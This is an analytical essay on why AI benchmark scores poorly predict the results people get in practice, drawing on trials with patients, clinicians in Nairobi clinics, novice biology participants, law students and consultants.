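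The scores are not enough to forecast how often a model will be right in a particular clinic. Healthcare workers in the MIT study accepted 64.9% of short answers, the best model completes 62% of PhysicianBench cases, and the best on CHI-Bench completes 25%. The first two figures measure different work by different standards, so their closeness is a coincidence. Wu and colleagues say that their harm rates describe the cases they selected, not the rate of harm in practice. They chose 100 cases from a database of 4,356 consultations for sufficient detail and clinical importance. Reviewers revised the recommendations or added details in 61% of the selected cases.

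*InclusionMed* could identify the country for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. A model that follows American guidelines and insurance rules could give poor advice elsewhere. The collection also has no benchmark designed for patients and the public, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model would help someone without medical training.

A hospital could estimate a model's error rate on its own cases by having specialists grade the model's answers to a random sample of past consultations, without seeing which system wrote them. The sample would have to be large to rule out rare but severe errors. If a model made no severe errors in 100 consultations, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 consultations without one.

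Forecasting a date is harder because successive models don't improve at every kind of medical work together, and reasoning scores alone can miss large changes in practical tasks. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, the average reasoning score rose from 37.8 to 51.0, while the average practical score rose from 8.9 to 37.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both score 48.9 for reasoning, but the practical score fell from 29.0 to 24.7 in the newer model. GPT-6 Luna costs about half as much per token, so OpenAI may have designed it to be cheaper rather than more capable.

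## What trials with lawyers, doctors and patients add

Most benchmark scores show what a model does alone with a complete prompt. In professional use, a person usually decides what to tell the model, which of its answers to believe and what to do, so the result also depends on the user. The model's score overstates that result if users leave out important facts or ignore good advice, and understates it if they correct the model's errors. Trials can show whether the score is too high or too low by comparing people who use a model with people who don't, and with the model alone.

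### What gets lost in a conversation

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues made both comparisons. In autumn 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to act as the patient in medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used its normal sources, mostly internet searches and existing knowledge. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and set the correct answers.

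| | Models alone | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | a little under half |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for the control group, who used their usual sources, as for people who used a chatbot.

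Users gave the models incomplete information and often overlooked their good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario. At most half of the people who saw a relevant condition then included one in their answer. If users had told the models everything but still overlooked half of the good suggestions, about 48% would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group. If they had instead adopted every good suggestion they saw, 69% would have. Helping users recognise good advice would therefore have made more difference than getting complete information from them.

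Good advice was hard to recognise because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Participants chose little better than chance, as 39% of the conditions they listed were relevant.

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. Other failures came from the models. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

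The trial's participants were paid £2.25 to play patients. Real patients can describe symptoms that a scenario leaves out and have more reason to read an answer carefully, but they may also be frightened or confused. The models are now two years old. The trial is good evidence that a capable model can fail to help its users, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is today.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people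 did. The trial included only three models, so it can't show whether a model with a higher exam score gives users better results.

A model that asks questions could get more of the facts. Google's AMIE, which is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviews the patient, keeps track of what it still needs to find out, and summarises its understanding so that the patient can correct it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it for 90% of patients, and its top three for 75%.

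Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans similar in quality to the physicians', although the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The physicians received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the comparison isn't fully independent. Seeing them may have improved the physicians' own diagnoses or steered the final diagnosis towards AMIE's list. The study also had no control group, and it excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and people who could only use a phone. It suggests that an AI interview can collect enough information for a useful list of diagnoses, but it doesn't show that anyone makes better decisions as a result. A randomized study would be better evidence, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes one under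 way with the virtual care company Included Health.

### Advice that professionals don't follow

Early studies found that professionals often gained little from AI, even though they should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the answer. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. They also cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

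The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

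Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' responses justified in only 28.4% of cases, although ignoring an alert can be right, since the clinician has seen the patient and the model has only the notes.

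The quality of GPT-4o's advice was a smaller problem for this tool than how seldom clinicians fully followed it. The advice was sound in 92% of alerts, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it, so sound advice in every alert would have changed little.

### From better work to better outcomes

An earlier study of the same tool was more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis, but the reviewers didn't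 know which clinicians had used the tool.

Reviewers who see only the notes can't fully separate better care from better record-keeping. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down an examination they had already done, the visit looks better in the notes even though the patient's care hasn't changed. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

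In the randomized trial, clinicians with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and wrote more complete notes and better treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, presents this as better decision-making. But the trial found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

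The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

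This result doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, even if patients of the same clinician were no more alike than other patients. This trial had about 4,700 in each.

Fourteen days is also too short to measure some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says AI Consult helped her catch a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medication, and the child may need surgery. Most of the value of that referral could come after the first two weeks. A longer trial could measure how often this happens, which a single case can't show.

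#### Laboratory work

A laboratory trial found a similar gap between good written answers and practical results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance.

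The researchers chose the models for their scores on written biology tests, and cite a review in which leading models beat experts on tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But only 5.2% of participants with the models completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The models' clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with the models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

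So few people completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimate of 1.4 times as many successes with the models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The result also shows how hard it is to forecast practical success from the knowledge models can supply. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with the models. Even their prediction for the internet group was almost twice the actual rate. Far fewer people than expected assembled DNA or produced virus particles. Growing cells went better than expected, even without the models. Yet it depends on skills usually learned from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye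 whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Whether a better model helps its users

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned law students to complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

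In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and other colleagues tested two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering. Each of the 127 students did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client, using each tool for two tasks and neither for the other two, according to Law Quadrangle (2025). LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports significant gains in quality and speed. In a later trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Using AI early in the work did not reduce the students' later understanding of the law.

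The improvement since GPT-4 may not come entirely from the models. The later trials had different participants and tasks, and students had probably used AI more by then. All three trials tested students rather than practising lawyers, who may have less to gain from the tools but be better at spotting the tools' errors. The trials measured the quality and speed of the work, not what happened to clients.

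A better test gives people different models in the same experiment, as Merali (2025) did in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. He randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models or none, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For self-contained analytical and writing tasks, he also had the models' own answers graded.

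| Models | Model alone | Professional with the model | Professional without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Strongest | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 | 3.5 |

The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, but the grades of the people using them didn't rise. With weaker models, the person and model together earned higher grades than either did alone. With the strongest models, their grades together were up to 1.7 points lower than the model's alone.

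Merali concludes that people actively made the best models' answers worse, which may be right, but the averages don't prove it. The models working alone received the full task, whereas a participant may have typed in only part of it, as many did in the Oxford trial. Some participants may therefore never have seen an answer worth a 6. Comparing each participant's chat with the work they submitted would show whether they spoiled good answers or never received them.

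Laziness does not fully explain this, because participants could double their pay by scoring 5 or more. Those with one of the strongest models could often have earned the bonus by pasting in the whole task and submitting the model's answer unchanged.

Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, so a 25-minute task would take 23 minutes a year later and about 16 and a half after five years. For tasks that required several steps with other software, the reduction was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though participants had only a text chat to help them. Better models helped people finish somewhat sooner, whereas a forecaster who looked only at the models' own grades would have expected much better work.

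Better models sometimes do improve the quality of people's work. In an earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no model. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Translation may differ because the source text contains nearly everything the model needs, so the user has less to leave out. A translator can also check the result against the original line by line. If this explanation is right, benchmark scores should forecast users' results best when the task is easy to describe and the result is easy to check. Both are hard for a client with a legal dispute or a patient with an illness.

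The gains in translation were four times larger for less skilled workers. An average across all users can therefore hide the difference between beginners and experts, and a trial with students may overstate how much experienced professionals would gain.

### What interfaces and training could change

If models give good advice that users don't receive or act on, better software and training could improve results without a better model. Penda's experience offers some support for this. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits, but the next version ran automatically. Penda also learned to time the feedback carefully, because clinicians found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to a patient. After too many warnings about missing history, it also made the criteria for red alerts less strict.

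Korom and colleagues found that the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests they learned to avoid some of the errors. But Penda introduced several changes together, so the study can't show which helped.

The later trial used a tool that already had these improvements, and clinicians still fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts. A pop-up can get someone to read a warning, but the clinic may still be too busy to act on it, or the patient may not pay for another test. Before redesigning the software again, researchers would need to ask clinicians why they rejected sound advice.

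The evidence on training is also mixed. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course on using language models before the trial. Among those with access to the models, heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. More training might have helped participants ask better questions, but some failures came from the models, which often suggested the wrong materials for one of the tasks, an error that beginners were unlikely to notice.

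Employers could also take the person out of most of the process. In Merali's experiment, the strongest models produced better reports on their own than professionals did when working with them. For self-contained tasks like these, the model's own score may become the better forecast as firms delegate more of the work. Removing the person doesn't help when only the client or patient knows the facts, or when someone has to be accountable for the decision.

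Researchers could separate the effects of the model and the interface by randomly assigning each user an older or newer model and one of two interfaces. One interface would be a plain chat, and the other would ask for missing facts and highlight the main recommendation. If the newer model helped only with the second interface, poor communication between users and the model would be limiting the results. If it helped equally with both, benchmark gains would be reaching users without a redesigned interface. The trial would also have to be quick. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, after developers had released several newer generations of models.
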